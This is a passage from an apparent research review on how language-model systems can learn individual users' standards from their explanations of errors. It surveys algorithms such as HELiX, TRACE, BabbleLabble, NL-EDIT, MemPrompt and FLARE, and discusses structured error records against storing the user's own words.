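Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest so far. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it acts on the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward, and the next comment helps show whether that prediction was right.

Under the three assumptions, its regret is at most of order

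T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. (The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.) Dividing by T shows that the bound on average regret falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many comments. A user who had already explained ten errors would need to explain 160. If the verifier's loss has a convenient mathematical form, such as a squared error, the first factor improves to T^(1/2), and halving the bound takes four times as many comments. These are worst-case guarantees, and learning may be much faster in practice. The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If every comment simply names the best action, the problem is trivial, yet its dimension can be infinite.

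The researchers tested a simplified version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In each turn, the model proposed a few hypotheses, such as where a ship might lie, and the best move under each. It then scored every move under every hypothesis. Games lasted up to 20 turns, and the Battleship tests used 20 maps. HELiX earned more reward than the same model did when it reasoned to a single hypothesis and move, but it used about four times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models process.

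The experiment shows the benefit of considering several hypotheses. It doesn't show how much an explanation adds to being told only that an answer was wrong, because both players received the same comments. The comments also came from the game's program, which never misreports a hit. In ten Battleship games that the researchers checked by hand, the model's proposals included the true hypothesis in about 96% of turns, but a person's standards are much harder to guess than a ship's position.

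### Do real users fit the assumptions?

The assumption that comments are unbiased allows random mistakes but not a consistent bias. Suppose a reader who is put off by the tone of a model's summaries always complains about their length. The hypothesis "this user wants shorter summaries" will fit the comments perfectly, and further complaints will only strengthen it. Xu and colleagues show that if the comments or the verifier are slightly biased, the regret bound gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret may never reach zero. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which proposes a method for matching users with language models, reports more reassuringly that misleading language raises regret "only additively". But these additions accumulate, so a user who misleads the system every week would still cause a lasting loss.

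False explanations can mislead a model more than false statements without reasons. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave the model Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise got wrong about 1% of the time. A note before the question that named a wrong option raised the error rate to about 14%. When a persuasive but false argument followed the note, the rate rose to 67%. Another model had written the arguments to be as convincing as possible. The questions had answers that didn't depend on the user, whereas people have more authority over their own standards than over facts, so a model should often defer to users about those standards. Still, the experiment shows that a model may change its answer because it was given an argument, even a bad one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns of the same danger when developers train models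 on critiques.

The true standard may also be missing from the learner's hypotheses. A learner that considers only one of the two meanings that "no hashtags" had in Shankar and colleagues' study can't recover the other by eliminating hypotheses. Criteria drift makes this worse, because the theory assumes that η* stays fixed. In its theoretical form, HELiX never restores a discarded hypothesis, so if a user rejects bullet points in March and wants them in April, the learner can't return to the right answer. A system for real users would need to let old evidence expire or reopen a discarded hypothesis when new comments contradict the current one.

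Even when the learner has the right hypothesis, its estimate of how much each violation matters may be wrong. If its estimate of a reward can be off by up to δ, the regret bound grows by an amount proportional to δT, so the learner could keep making the same poor trade-offs.

The remaining assumption is that the learner can interpret comments correctly. If it misreads one, it may rule out responses that the user would have liked. Li, Jiang and Li's algorithm, TRACE, reduces this risk by testing a constraint that it extracts from a comment before adopting it. TRACE produces several responses that satisfy the constraint and adopts it only if none of the user's comments on those responses contradicts it. If TRACE is testing "films from the 1980s", the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that constraint and suggests another. The reply "I wanted a comedy" doesn't contradict it,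 because it adds a requirement unrelated to the decade.

In a film-recommendation task, TRACE ended with a suitable film in 73% of trials when it could get comments on 20 recommendations, and in 86% when it could get them on 60. The best of the ordinary prompting methods reached 42% and 48% with the same comments. The hidden constraints were fixed and came from a known list. Few people would comment on 20 films to get one good recommendation, so a real system could test only the constraints where a mistake would do the most harm.

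A model can interpret a comment correctly and still not act on it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model with access to nearly complete answers wrote feedback, and another used it to retry each problem. The second model still stopped improving before it reached the accuracy that the feedback should have made possible. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback rather than to poor feedback. Newer models may resist less. Feedback usually helps with the current response, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a gain of 9 to 35 percentage points.

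### What a user leaves unmentioned

An explanation may also give information about things it doesn't mention. If a person chooses a mushroom "because of its colour", a listener will probably infer that its weight didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to get more training data from each comparison. "Pragmatic" here refers to pragmatics, the study of what speakers imply beyond the literal meaning of their words.

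In one method, users say which of two items they prefer and which features mattered to the choice. The method assumes that the other features were irrelevant, so it creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the items and keeping the same preference. For example, suppose a user prefers an item with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2), and says that only the first feature mattered. The method adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If two mushrooms differ in six features and the user names two, there are 15 ways to swap some or all of the other four, so one explained choice produces 16 comparisons, including the original.

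Peng and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model that scores a mushroom by adding up weighted scores for its features. They also asked which mushroom had the better colour, the better shape and so on. With simulated users, the full method learned the right scores from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. Naming features and comparing mushrooms feature by feature each helped on their own. The benefit was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because the method could then rule out the five that the user didn't name.

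The method also beat ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task that used descriptions people had written. GPT-4 turned remarks such as "american or delta prefered" into lists of relevant features. In a final study, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. The full method again learned fastest, and its users didn't report significantly more frustration than people who only made comparisons, although with groups of 12 a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The researchers gave participants the scoring rules, so the study shows that people can describe a rule they have just read, but not that they can fully describe their own.

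What a user leaves out of a complaint about a chatbot's answer is less informative than what people left out when Peng and colleagues asked them what was important. A user who complains unprompted may stop after the worst fault, so the statistician who writes only "you dropped patients" may still need a Bayesian prior. A user may also not mention a standard because the response already meets it. Someone who gets a polite answer has no reason to ask for politeness, so their silence doesn't show that they would accept rudeness.

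Swapping partly protects against this last mistake. If both items are equally polite, exchanging that feature changes nothing, so the method draws no conclusion about politeness. Peng and colleagues also considered giving unmentioned features any possible value, which would assume that those features never matter. They chose the more cautious swap, which assumes only that the difference between these two items didn't matter. A complaint about a single response is harder to use this way because there is no second item to swap with.

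How much a learner should infer from silence depends on how thoroughly the user explains errors. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a missing prior bothers the statistician, who then complains about something else. Assume also that users never complain about things that don't bother them. If this user mentions 90% of the faults that bother them, silence lowers the chance to about 9%. If the user mentions only 30%, silence lowers it to 41%, which is too high to rule out the objection. Because many users put little effort into feedback, a system should usually treat an unmentioned standard as undecided.

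### Wrong answers with and without explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested whether written explanations help at all when a model can see both the mistake and the correct answer. They gave seven models prompts containing eight worked maths problems, in three versions:

- the correct answers only
- a wrong answer and the correct one for each problem
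- the same pairs, plus a rationale that said what was wrong and how to fix it

GPT-4 wrote the rationales. On four maths datasets, the models then solved new problems, corrected wrong answers, and judged whether answers or single steps were right.

The pairs without rationales beat the pairs with rationales in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. On average, removing the rationales raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points for solving problems and 2.2 points for correcting answers. The score for judging whole answers rose by 6.2 points. The pairs also beat correct answers alone in 85% of combinations. Longer prompts don't account for this, because the pairs still won in over 80% of cases when the researchers added six more correct examples to match the length.

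The models could apparently work out the reasons themselves. They wrote explanations while judging answers, and four annotators rated these explanations from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.98 for models that had seen only pairs, 1.01 for models that had also seen rationales, and 0.68 for models that had seen only correct answers.

*FLEx*, by contrast, found that explanations were essential. The researchers grouped a model's errors by similarity and chose a typical one from each group. A person then wrote an explanation for each and revised it until the model answered correctly after reading it. If several attempts failed, the researchers moved on to a similar error. GPT-4o mini condensed the resulting 4 to 11 explanations into a summary averaging 162 tokens, which the researchers placed before every new question.

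The researchers tested 11 models on CounterBench (counterfactual reasoning), GSM8K (school maths) and ReasonIF (instructions about the form of the model's reasoning). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking the same models to reason step by step without this text.

| Text added to the prompt | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of verified explanations | +8.66 | +1.55 | +11.99 |
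| The explanations without a summary | +2.22 | −5.96 | −2.34 |
| Summary of unverified explanations | −2.49 | −8.31 | −0.50 |
| Summary of correct solutions | +0.34 | −2.11 | −0.25 |

The average gain in the first row is 7.4 points, although the paper gives it as 8.95.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Alazraki and colleagues put their rationales into the prompt without condensing them, and when *FLEx* did the same with its own explanations, accuracy fell on two of the three benchmarks. Both experiments also used GSM8K, where explanations made little difference. Alazraki and colleagues' average accuracy at solving GSM8K problems was 71.4% with correct answers alone, 75.1% with pairs and 72.6% with pairs plus rationales. The last figure is 1.2 points above correct answers alone, close to the 1.5-point gain that *FLEx* reports, though the models and baselines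 differ.

The task therefore explains part of the disagreement. Models have already learned the rules of arithmetic, so they can often find a mistake by comparing the wrong answer with the correct one. *FLEx* made its largest gains on other kinds of problem, especially on instructions about how to reason. The explanations also worked better when condensed into general advice than in their original form.

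Verification may matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People wrote the verified explanations and GPT-4o mini wrote the unverified ones, so the difference could be due to who wrote them rather than the checking. The procedure also discarded errors that no explanation could fix, which isn't possible with a user's complaints. A system could still test a user's explanation by using it to revise the response, then storing the lesson only if the user accepts the new version.

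Neither experiment had personal content, so it can't explain the difference. An older study suggests why explanations might be more useful for personal standards. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, argued that an explanation can only help if it contains something that the model doesn't know and can't easily infer. They built an artificial task in which the model had to determine whether one number appeared more often than another in a sequence. An arbitrary code specified which numbers to compare, and explanations of earlier examples revealed what the code meant. A model that could look up these explanations got over 95% right, while models without them stayed below 65%. The same method brought no improvement on three ordinary language datasets.

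One person's standards are like that code because a model can't know them until someone states them or provides an example. It may know a great deal about Bayesian statistics without knowing that this team requires it. A corrected response could sometimes serve as the example, as in Alazraki and colleagues' pairs. If a posterior probability replaces a p-value, the change suggests what the user wants. An explanation should add most when the correction doesn't reveal its reason, as when including the missing patients changes only a number. None of these studies compared explanations with corrected responses for the standards of real individuals, so we don't yet know how much more an explanation would add.

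## Turning one explanation into a structured record

A system can store an explanation for later conversations by breaking it into error records, with separate fields for the faulty passage, the standard it broke and the requests that standard applies to. The format below was devised for this report, and applying it to the statistician's complaint shows how much the system has to guess.

### The statistician's reply, field by field

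Suppose the model's summary reported "no effect (p = 0.08)", calculated only from patients who completed their treatment, and the user replied: "This is wrong. We want the probability that the benefit exceeds our threshold, we use Bayesian priors, and we must analyse everyone randomised, including those who stopped taking it." A system could turn this reply into records in seven steps.

1. *Split the reply.* It contains three complaints, and each needs its own record because the team could change one standard and keep the others. The words "no effect", which the statistician didn't mention, are a mistake for any reader and belong in a general list of the model's errors.
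2. *Resolve the references.* "This" is the summary, and "it" is the drug. "Our threshold" is a number that the system must look up in the trial's protocol or ask for. "We" suggests that the standards belong to the team, so they may apply to a colleague's requests but not to the statistician's work elsewhere.
3. *Locate the faulty passage.* The p-value is easy to point to. The missing prior is an omission, so no particular words are at fault. The mistake about patients lies in the calculation, and 0.08 looks the same whether or not it includes everyone.
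4. *Name the standard and its kind.* The complaints concern a goal, a domain assumption and a constraint. The word "must" is the only sign that the constraint is stricter than the other two.
5. *State the scope and exceptions.* The reply gives neither.
6. *Add the correction, if there is one.* The complaints about the probability and the patients imply what to do. The complaint about priors doesn't say which prior to use.
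7. *Keep the user's words and a confidence level.* The quotation lets someone check the interpretation later. The confidence level describes how sure the system is of its interpretation, not how strongly the user feels.

In the finished records, an asterisk marks what the system inferred, and "unknown" marks what the user never supplied and the system can't safely infer.

| Field | Probability | Prior | Patients |
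|---|---|---|---|
| User's words | "We want the probability that the benefit exceeds our threshold" | "we use Bayesian priors" | "we must analyse everyone randomised, including those who stopped taking it" |
| Faulty passage | "no effect (p = 0.08)"* | None (omission)* | The calculation behind 0.08* |
| Standard | Give the probability that the benefit exceeds the threshold | Use a prior | Include all randomised patients |
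| Kind | Goal* | Domain assumption* | Constraint* |
| Strictness | Unknown | Unknown | Binding |
| Scope | Summaries of this trial's results* | This team's own analyses* | This trial's main analysis* |
| Exceptions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Correction | Report that probability (threshold unknown) | Unknown | Recalculate with everyone (treatment of missing outcomes unknown) |
| Confidence in the standard | High | Medium | High |
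| Confidence in the scope | Low | Low | Low |

The statistician supplied the standards, one sign of strictness and parts of two corrections, and the system guessed every passage, kind and scope. The system should write "unknown" rather than leave a field empty, because a program might take an empty list of exceptions to mean that there are none.

### Two readings of one complaint

The scope in the last record reflects only one reading of the complaint about patients. On a strict reading, no analysis of this trial may leave out anyone randomised. On a looser reading, the main analysis must include everyone randomised, but the team may also run a per-protocol analysis of the patients who kept to the treatment plan. The original summary is wrong on both readings, so the complaint doesn't show which one the user meant.

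The two readings differ on a later request such as "Now summarise the results for patients who completed treatment." On the strict reading, the model should object. On the looser one, it should write the summary and label it clearly. The system could therefore ask, "Does your rule also exclude a separate per-protocol analysis?" People who hold either view would probably say yes to a vaguer question, such as "Should I always include everyone randomised?" The system could also wait to ask until someone requests such an analysis, since the ambiguity does no harm until then.

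Some systems already ask questions before they store or repair anything. In *FeedAIde* (2026), a tool for reporting problems with apps, a model asks two follow-up questions and then fills in a structured report. The report has separate fields for what the user wanted to communicate and the technical version for developers, so a developer can notice when the two don't match. *Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) uses a series of questions to identify what went wrong in a hand-built language system and where, though this has been demonstrated only on synthetic examples. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a model extract a rule's scope, conditions and exceptions along with exact quotations, and stores no rule if its scope remains unclear.

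### When the target language was fixed

Researchers used semantic parsers to convert explanations into formal records well before chatbots could do it. A semantic parser is a program that translates a sentence into an expression a computer can run. Three projects from 2018 to 2021 did this with some success, each using a formal language its designers had fixed in advance.

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built BabbleLabble to find relationships in text, such as whether a sentence suggests that two people are married. An annotator labelled an example and explained the label, for instance by saying that "her husband" came within three words of the second name. The system then worked in four steps:

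1. A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates turned the explanation into every labelling function it might mean. A labelling function is a small program that marks a sentence as true or false, or abstains.
2. A filter discarded functions that gave the wrong label to the annotator's own example. This removed many misreadings, such as taking "right before" to mean "to the right".
3. Further filters removed functions that gave every sentence the same label or duplicated another function. If several functions from one explanation survived, the system kept the one that applied to the fewest sentences.
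4. The remaining functions labelled thousands of new sentences. The system estimated how reliable each function was from its conflicts with the others, combined their votes, and trained a classifier on the result.

Thirty explanations produced an average F1 score of 46.6 over three tasks, while sixty plain labels, which took the same time to collect, produced 30.2. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect.) On the marriage task, the 30 explanations scored 50.1 and 3,000 labels scored 41.8, though 10,000 labels did better than the explanations. On a task about proteins, 150 labels were almost as good as 30 explanations.

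The parser's accuracy hardly affected the average score. Only 10% to 23% of the functions it produced were correct, but 84% to 89% of those left after filtering were. Using perfect parses instead raised the average score from 46.6 to 46.8, whereas removing the filters lowered it to 31.2.

The filter in the second step would also work for error records, because a correct record must imply that the response the user complained about was wrong. If a system misread the statistician as wanting to exclude patients who stopped the drug, the resulting record would imply that the original summary was right, so the system could discard the record. Both readings of the rule about patients would pass this test. If the system then followed BabbleLabble in preferring the narrowest function, it would choose the looser reading, because that reading forbids less. This is often a sensible default, since the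 user will probably notice and complain if a rule is too narrow, but may not find out why an answer changed if the rule is too broad.

BabbleLabble's tolerance of wrong parses is less reassuring when the goal is to learn an individual's standard. Hancock and colleagues could find a more accurate function 57% of the time by changing one element of a correctly parsed one. One annotator's rule, that "husband" appears right before the first name, was 13.6% accurate, but the same rule for the second name was 66.2% accurate. The change was an improvement because the annotators' reasons were clues to a fact that other people could check. The statistician's rule about patients is itself the standard, so a slightly different rule would be wrong. Matters of taste are closer to BabbleLabble's case, because a stated reason may be only a rough clue to what the user likes.

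### Learning to interpret corrections

BabbleLabble's parser didn't learn from experience. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019) trained a parser on people's corrections while also training a second parser to interpret those corrections. The first parser turned questions about emails and people's careers into formal queries. The system restated its interpretation in English, and a person replied with a correction such as "Yes, but I also want you to count".

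Call the question u, the correction f, the rejected query ŷ and the query the person really meant y. Nobody tells the system y, so it looks for a query that both parsers consider likely:

P(y | u, f, ŷ) ∝ P_task(y | u) × P_feedback(y | u, f, ŷ)

It starts with a query drawn from the task parser, which sees only the question. The feedback parser, which also sees the correction, then proposes alternatives. The system accepts each proposal with probability

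min(1, P_task(proposed | u) / P_task(current | u))

and rejects any proposal identical to ŷ. Of the accepted queries, it picks the one with the highest product of the two parsers' probabilities, then adjusts both parsers to make that query more likely. Since neither parser can interpret anything at first, both begin by training on 300 questions with known correct queries.

Labutov and colleagues collected 4,321 replies to 2,271 questions and tested the task parser on another 1,285 questions. The version that used corrections beat the versions that ignored them, and its lead grew as it received more corrections. Telling the parser only that its output ŷ was wrong helped much less. This is direct evidence that the wording of a correction can add useful information to a bare "wrong", although the people replying explained what the question meant rather than why someone needed the answer.

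The researchers could also measure how often the replies were mistaken, since they knew the correct query for every question and the crowdworkers who wrote the replies recorded how many corrections each one contained. About 4% of replies "corrected" an interpretation that was already right, and about 1% accepted a wrong one. Workers missed more errors when the query was complex. These figures probably understate how often replies were wrong, because a reply that correctly rejected an interpretation but gave the wrong fix counted as neither kind of mistake. The workers were also responding to questions the researchers showed them, so the figures don't measure how often people misstate their own wishes.

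### NL-EDIT

*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) simplified the problem by having the parser produce only the changes to a query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. A person read a plain-English description of a faulty query and wrote what to change. The parser converted this feedback into a list of items to add to or remove from the query, and an ordinary program applied the list.

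The parser had to use context, because "find last name" could mean replacing the first name or adding the last name to it. If the original question asked for full names, adding was right. Elgohary and colleagues first trained the parser on 50,000 artificial examples, which they made by introducing errors into correct queries and describing the fixes with templates. They then trained it on 7,481 examples with feedback written by people.

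On 962 test cases, NL-EDIT fully corrected 41.2% of the queries, compared with 25.2% for the best earlier system. But a version of NL-EDIT that never saw the feedback still corrected 19.8%, because the program that wrote the original queries made predictable mistakes. NL-EDIT reduced the number of errors in 72% of the queries and increased it in 17%.

The researchers then tried it on errors from three stronger query-writing programs, without retraining it.

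| Program that wrote the query | Share of wrong queries NL-EDIT fixed | Overall accuracy without feedback | Overall accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.1% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| EditSQL | 28.0% | 57.6% | 66.6% |
| TaBERT | 22.7% | 65.2% | 71.1% |
| RAT-SQL | 21.3% | 69.7% | 74.0% |

The benefit shrank as the programs improved, because the remaining errors were mostly in complicated queries. Elgohary and colleagues suspect the main difficulty was finding the faulty part of a long query. Explanations to chatbots may run into the same difficulty. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of complaints will concern faults that are hard to locate, like the calculation behind the statistician's 0.08.

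When NL-EDIT failed on queries with a single error, it had often made the right change and then an unnecessary one. For example, when a user asked it to remove a condition about the country, it also removed the condition naming the airport. Users can spot an extra edit to a query by reading the new version. An extra condition in a stored record would be harder to notice because it might not affect anything until weeks later.

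### Language models as parsers

More recent systems use general language models to interpret feedback, and many store a lesson as well as repairing the current answer. *GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a system for companies whose staff query databases using in-house terms. One company uses "QoQFP" for quarter-over-quarter financial performance and has its own way of calculating it. When a query goes wrong, an expert explains the problem in free text, and a model suggests changes to a stored collection of instructions and examples. The expert chooses which changes to try, reruns the query and revises the feedback until the result is right. Before the changes can affect later queries, they must pass regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it did before, and a person must approve them.

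GenEdit can therefore learn a domain assumption, whereas NL-EDIT could only fix the current query. In a test on a sample from the BIRD benchmark, removing the stored instructions reduced accuracy from 60.6% to 50.0%. The system builds its initial instructions from documents and past queries, so this result supports storing domain knowledge but doesn't show how well the model extracts it from complaints. *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL* (Urban, Ding and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, improving accuracy by up to 14.9% with lessons drawn from earlier feedback conversations.

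*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to question answering. Its system, FLARE, first rewrites each comment so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes "The current president of the US is Donald Trump as of 2025." A model then separates factual corrections from guidelines on style and structure, and stores both with a cleaned-up version of the question. When a similar question arrives, FLARE adds the corrections to the model's source material and the guidelines to its instructions. On 30 questions about recent events, this raised the average score given by an LLM judge from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5.

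The rewritten comment about the president includes a date that the user didn't give. The date helps here because the office changes hands, but the model decided the comment's scope for the user. The statistician's rule about patients also doesn't clearly fit either of FLARE's two categories, since it is neither a fact about the world nor a matter of style. Because the system finds stored feedback by comparing questions for similarity, one person's wish for a Bayesian summary could change someone else's answer.

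*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to storing scope. Its system attaches conditions to each lesson, describing the kinds of database query the lesson helps with. It derives them by analysing the model's mistakes, which is possible when a query has a right answer. The statistician's exceptions have to come from the team or its documents instead.

### Error annotation in translation

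Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used format for recording translation errors. An annotator highlights the faulty span of text, chooses a category such as accuracy, terminology or style, and rates the severity. In a common scoring scheme, a minor error carries a penalty of one point and a major error a penalty of five.

MQM is a useful starting point because annotators can apply it to any text and others can count and compare the results. Its severity rating resembles the strictness field in the statistician's records, though it describes a single error rather than a standing rule. But an MQM-style annotation of the trial summary might contain only "no effect (p = 0.08)", "accuracy" and "major". It wouldn't include the scope or the reason, and without the reason a reader couldn't tell whether the team objected to the p-value or to the patients used to calculate it.

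Translators usually don't need these fields because they agree on a project's audience, terminology and style before anyone annotates errors. For an individual user, the system is still trying to learn those specifications.

Omissions are also difficult to record. A translation annotator can mark the part of the original text that the translator left out, but the trial data contain no passage saying that a summary needs a prior. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a format requires spans anyway. GPT-4o wrote critiques of responses and listed the good and poor spans. In one example, it criticized a summary for omitting a writer's worry about rejection, but listed "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor spans. Someone who later saw only the spans might conclude that the user disliked those phrases.

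Even when an error has a specific location, that location is hard to find. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model to produce critiques and spans of this kind. It found 71% of the tokens in poor spans in code, but only 43% in summaries and 22% in answers to general questions.

### Why there is no correct parse to aim for

The older parsers succeeded partly because they had a fixed vocabulary. NL-EDIT's edits could refer only to the parts of an SQL query and the tables and columns of a known database. BabbleLabble's designers collected 500 explanations, supported the concepts that people used most, and showed annotators which concepts they could use. Of the explanations that produced no correct function, only 4% referred to an unsupported concept. Most of the others used phrasing that the parser didn't recognise.

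Language models cope with unfamiliar phrasing far better, but they can't list the concepts people might use to judge a response. Designers could file a complaint such as "The flow is not natural" under "style", but that wouldn't show what this user meant.

The second advantage was that both studies had known correct answers. Elgohary and colleagues could compare a corrected query with the right one, and Labutov and colleagues could count mistaken replies because they knew what each question meant. For the statistician's rule, a trial protocol might provide the answer. Most goals and tastes have no such document, and a user may not have decided where a standard stops applying until someone asks. Two careful people could then record the same complaint differently without either making a mistake.

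A developer therefore can't score a model's records simply by comparing them with experts' records. High agreement would show that the model parses complaints as the experts do, but both could be wrong about this user. The user could confirm each record instead, but people tend to accept plausible accounts of their own reasons, as the experiments on choice blindness found. Checking whether a record predicts the user's later judgements avoids some of this problem, though it takes longer.

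### A shared schema or the user's own words?

A schema is a fixed set of fields that every record must use. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of systems that repair software, describes such structured text as a middle ground between free language and more formal representations. With a schema, a program can find the standards that apply to one trial, detect that two of them conflict, or list those whose scope is still unknown. The user can also correct one field without rewriting the whole explanation. If different products used the same schema, users could move their standards between them.

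*RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for structured records. In its system, several copies of a language model work on a task together and record the problems they find. A full record gives the type of problem, the part of the project it affects, a description and the supporting evidence. The researchers changed only how the system represented problems, and averaged its scores over three benchmarks.

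| How the system recorded a problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| No record, immediate repair | 63.2 |
| Free-text description | 61.4 |
| Separate fields without evidence | 62.5 |
| Separate fields with evidence | 73.1 |

The fields alone made almost no difference, so the gain depended on including the evidence. The experiment didn't test free text with evidence, which might have worked just as well. The problems also came from running the task rather than from users. In an error record, the closest equivalent to this evidence is the user's exact words and the response they were about, which is a good reason to keep both.

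One reason to leave explanations as text is that people seldom write them with a schema in mind. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, point out that real feedback is often imprecise and identifies a problem without giving a fix. NL-EDIT can't do much with "this part is inconsistent" because the comment contains no edit. The paper's system, MERCURIE, passes the feedback unparsed to a second model, which produces a corrected version of the output. In this case the output was a graph of causes and effects, and the feedback pointed out repeated nodes. MERCURIE reduced the average number of repeated nodes per graph from 2.11 to 1.25.

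This is weaker support for free text than it seems. People found the graphs hard to check, so Madaan and colleagues wrote a program to detect repetitions and generate the feedback. The second model learned from regular, accurate messages about one kind of fault and never had to interpret the imprecise human comments that motivated the design.

A better argument for keeping the text is that parsing forces the system to decide early what the user meant. If it must fill in a scope field today, it may choose wrongly, and every later answer will depend on that choice. If it keeps the sentence "we must analyse everyone randomised", it can interpret the sentence later, perhaps with a better model, when a per-protocol request arrives. But it may interpret the sentence differently each time, and the user has no stable rule to inspect.

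The categories don't have to be fixed in advance. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for models that keep track of projects, has a model rewrite each critique as a standalone statement and then look for recurring types of issue. The model is told not to force every critique into a type. This procedure works best with many critiques, but one user might explain only a few errors in a year.

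Storing both the original text and the fields avoids most of these problems. The system would treat the user's message and the response it criticised as authoritative, and use the fields as an index that it could rebuild whenever the user added an exception or a better parser became available. If the statistician later asked for a per-protocol analysis, the system could find the rule through its fields and reread the original sentence. Because that sentence doesn't settle whether the rule applies, the system could then ask the statistician. None of these studies compared this approach with saving the text alone using real people's explanations of their own standards, so it is not known how much the fields would help.

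## Keeping explanations as text: recalled notes, principles and rubrics

A system can also save the user's comment as plain text and add it to the prompt when a similar request arrives. This requires no schema or training, and the user can read everything the system has kept. But a comment helps only if the system finds it when it applies. Some systems condense many comments into a list of principles or a rubric, so they rely less on finding individual comments.

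### MemPrompt and FLARE

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, stored comments for GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. GPT-3 often misread short questions. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", it could answer "wood", which only sounds similar. MemPrompt deals with this in five steps:

1. The model gives its answer along with its interpretation of the question: "The homophone of good is: wood."
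2. The user corrects the interpretation by explaining that "similar to" means similar in meaning.
3. The system stores the comment together with the question that prompted it.
4. When a new question arrives, the system looks for the most similar stored question.
5. If the two are similar enough, the system attaches the stored comment to the new question. A user who asks for a word similar to "surprised" then gets a synonym.

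The second step lets people correct the model even when they can't judge its answer. Someone who doesn't know the right word can still see that the model has answered a different question. If the trial summary had begun with the interpretation "p-value for patients who completed treatment", the statistician would easily have seen that patients were missing.

In tests with a simulated user, MemPrompt raised GPT-3's accuracy in interpreting questions about word relationships from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with the most recent comments, without any search, reached 80%. On scrambled-word puzzles, this simpler approach did as well as MemPrompt (91% against 90%). The simulated user's comments came from the test data, so they were always right and would have suited anyone who asked the same question. The results show that a model can reuse a clarification, but not that it can learn a standard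 on which people differ.

FLARE, the question-answering system by Pelc and colleagues, follows the same design but does more to prepare the comments. A model rewrites each comment so that it makes sense alone, then writes a short question that the comment would help to answer. Another step merges duplicate comments and tries to resolve conflicts. The system then converts each question into an embedding so that it can compare questions by meaning. When someone asks a new question, the system retrieves the comments whose questions have a similarity of at least 0.85 to it.

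Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on 210 comments written over a year by real users of an internal Intel system after they had marked an answer as bad. FLARE found relevant comments for 76 of 80 test questions, but it only had to recognise rewordings of questions the users had already asked. The answers used the comments only 61% of the time, since a model may not follow a comment in its prompt.

In one failure, a user had complained that an answer about a feature should at least point to the right entry in JIRA, a program for tracking technical issues. FLARE later described the feature without mentioning the entry. The researchers suggest that FLARE should have learned to include JIRA entries whenever it describes an architectural feature. The user may well have wanted that, but the complaint was about "this architectural feature", so the broader rule is a guess about how widely the complaint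 applied.

MemPrompt and FLARE can reuse one person's comment for someone else, but the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps each user's notes separate. One model discards comments with no useful information, and another condenses the rest into short notes.

### Standards that apply across topics

Searching by similarity works if the same comments apply to similar requests. Suppose the statistician's comment, "We decide by the probability that the benefit exceeds our threshold", is stored with the request "Summarise the results of our drug trial". The statistician later asks, "How many patients should our next study recruit?" The comment applies here too, because the study must be large enough to have a good chance of meeting the team's criterion. A common formula instead gives the number needed for a good chance of a p-value below 0.05. The two requests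 have so little in common that the search could easily miss the comment. If the statistician asked for a summary of a rival company's trial, the search would probably find the comment, though it may not apply there.

*Madeleine* (2026) measured how often this kind of search fails, using the life stories of simulated people. Two ordinary embedding models failed to place a relevant item among their top ten results 11% and 13% of the time when cause and effect linked the item to the new situation, and between 33% and 43% of the time when the link was a goal or a value. In one example, John takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding and later gets everyone dancing at an office party. One of the models ranked the relevant item 39th. Training an embedding model on such associations reduced the failure rate for goals and values to between 20% and 24%. The study tested goals in people's lives, but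 a search for standards for judging responses faces the same difficulty.

Constraints are also hard to retrieve. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model recalls an earlier constraint when a later, harmless-looking request makes it relevant. In three of its test types, the constraint was about as similar to that request as the unrelated conversation in between was, so a similarity search would have had almost no basis for picking it out.

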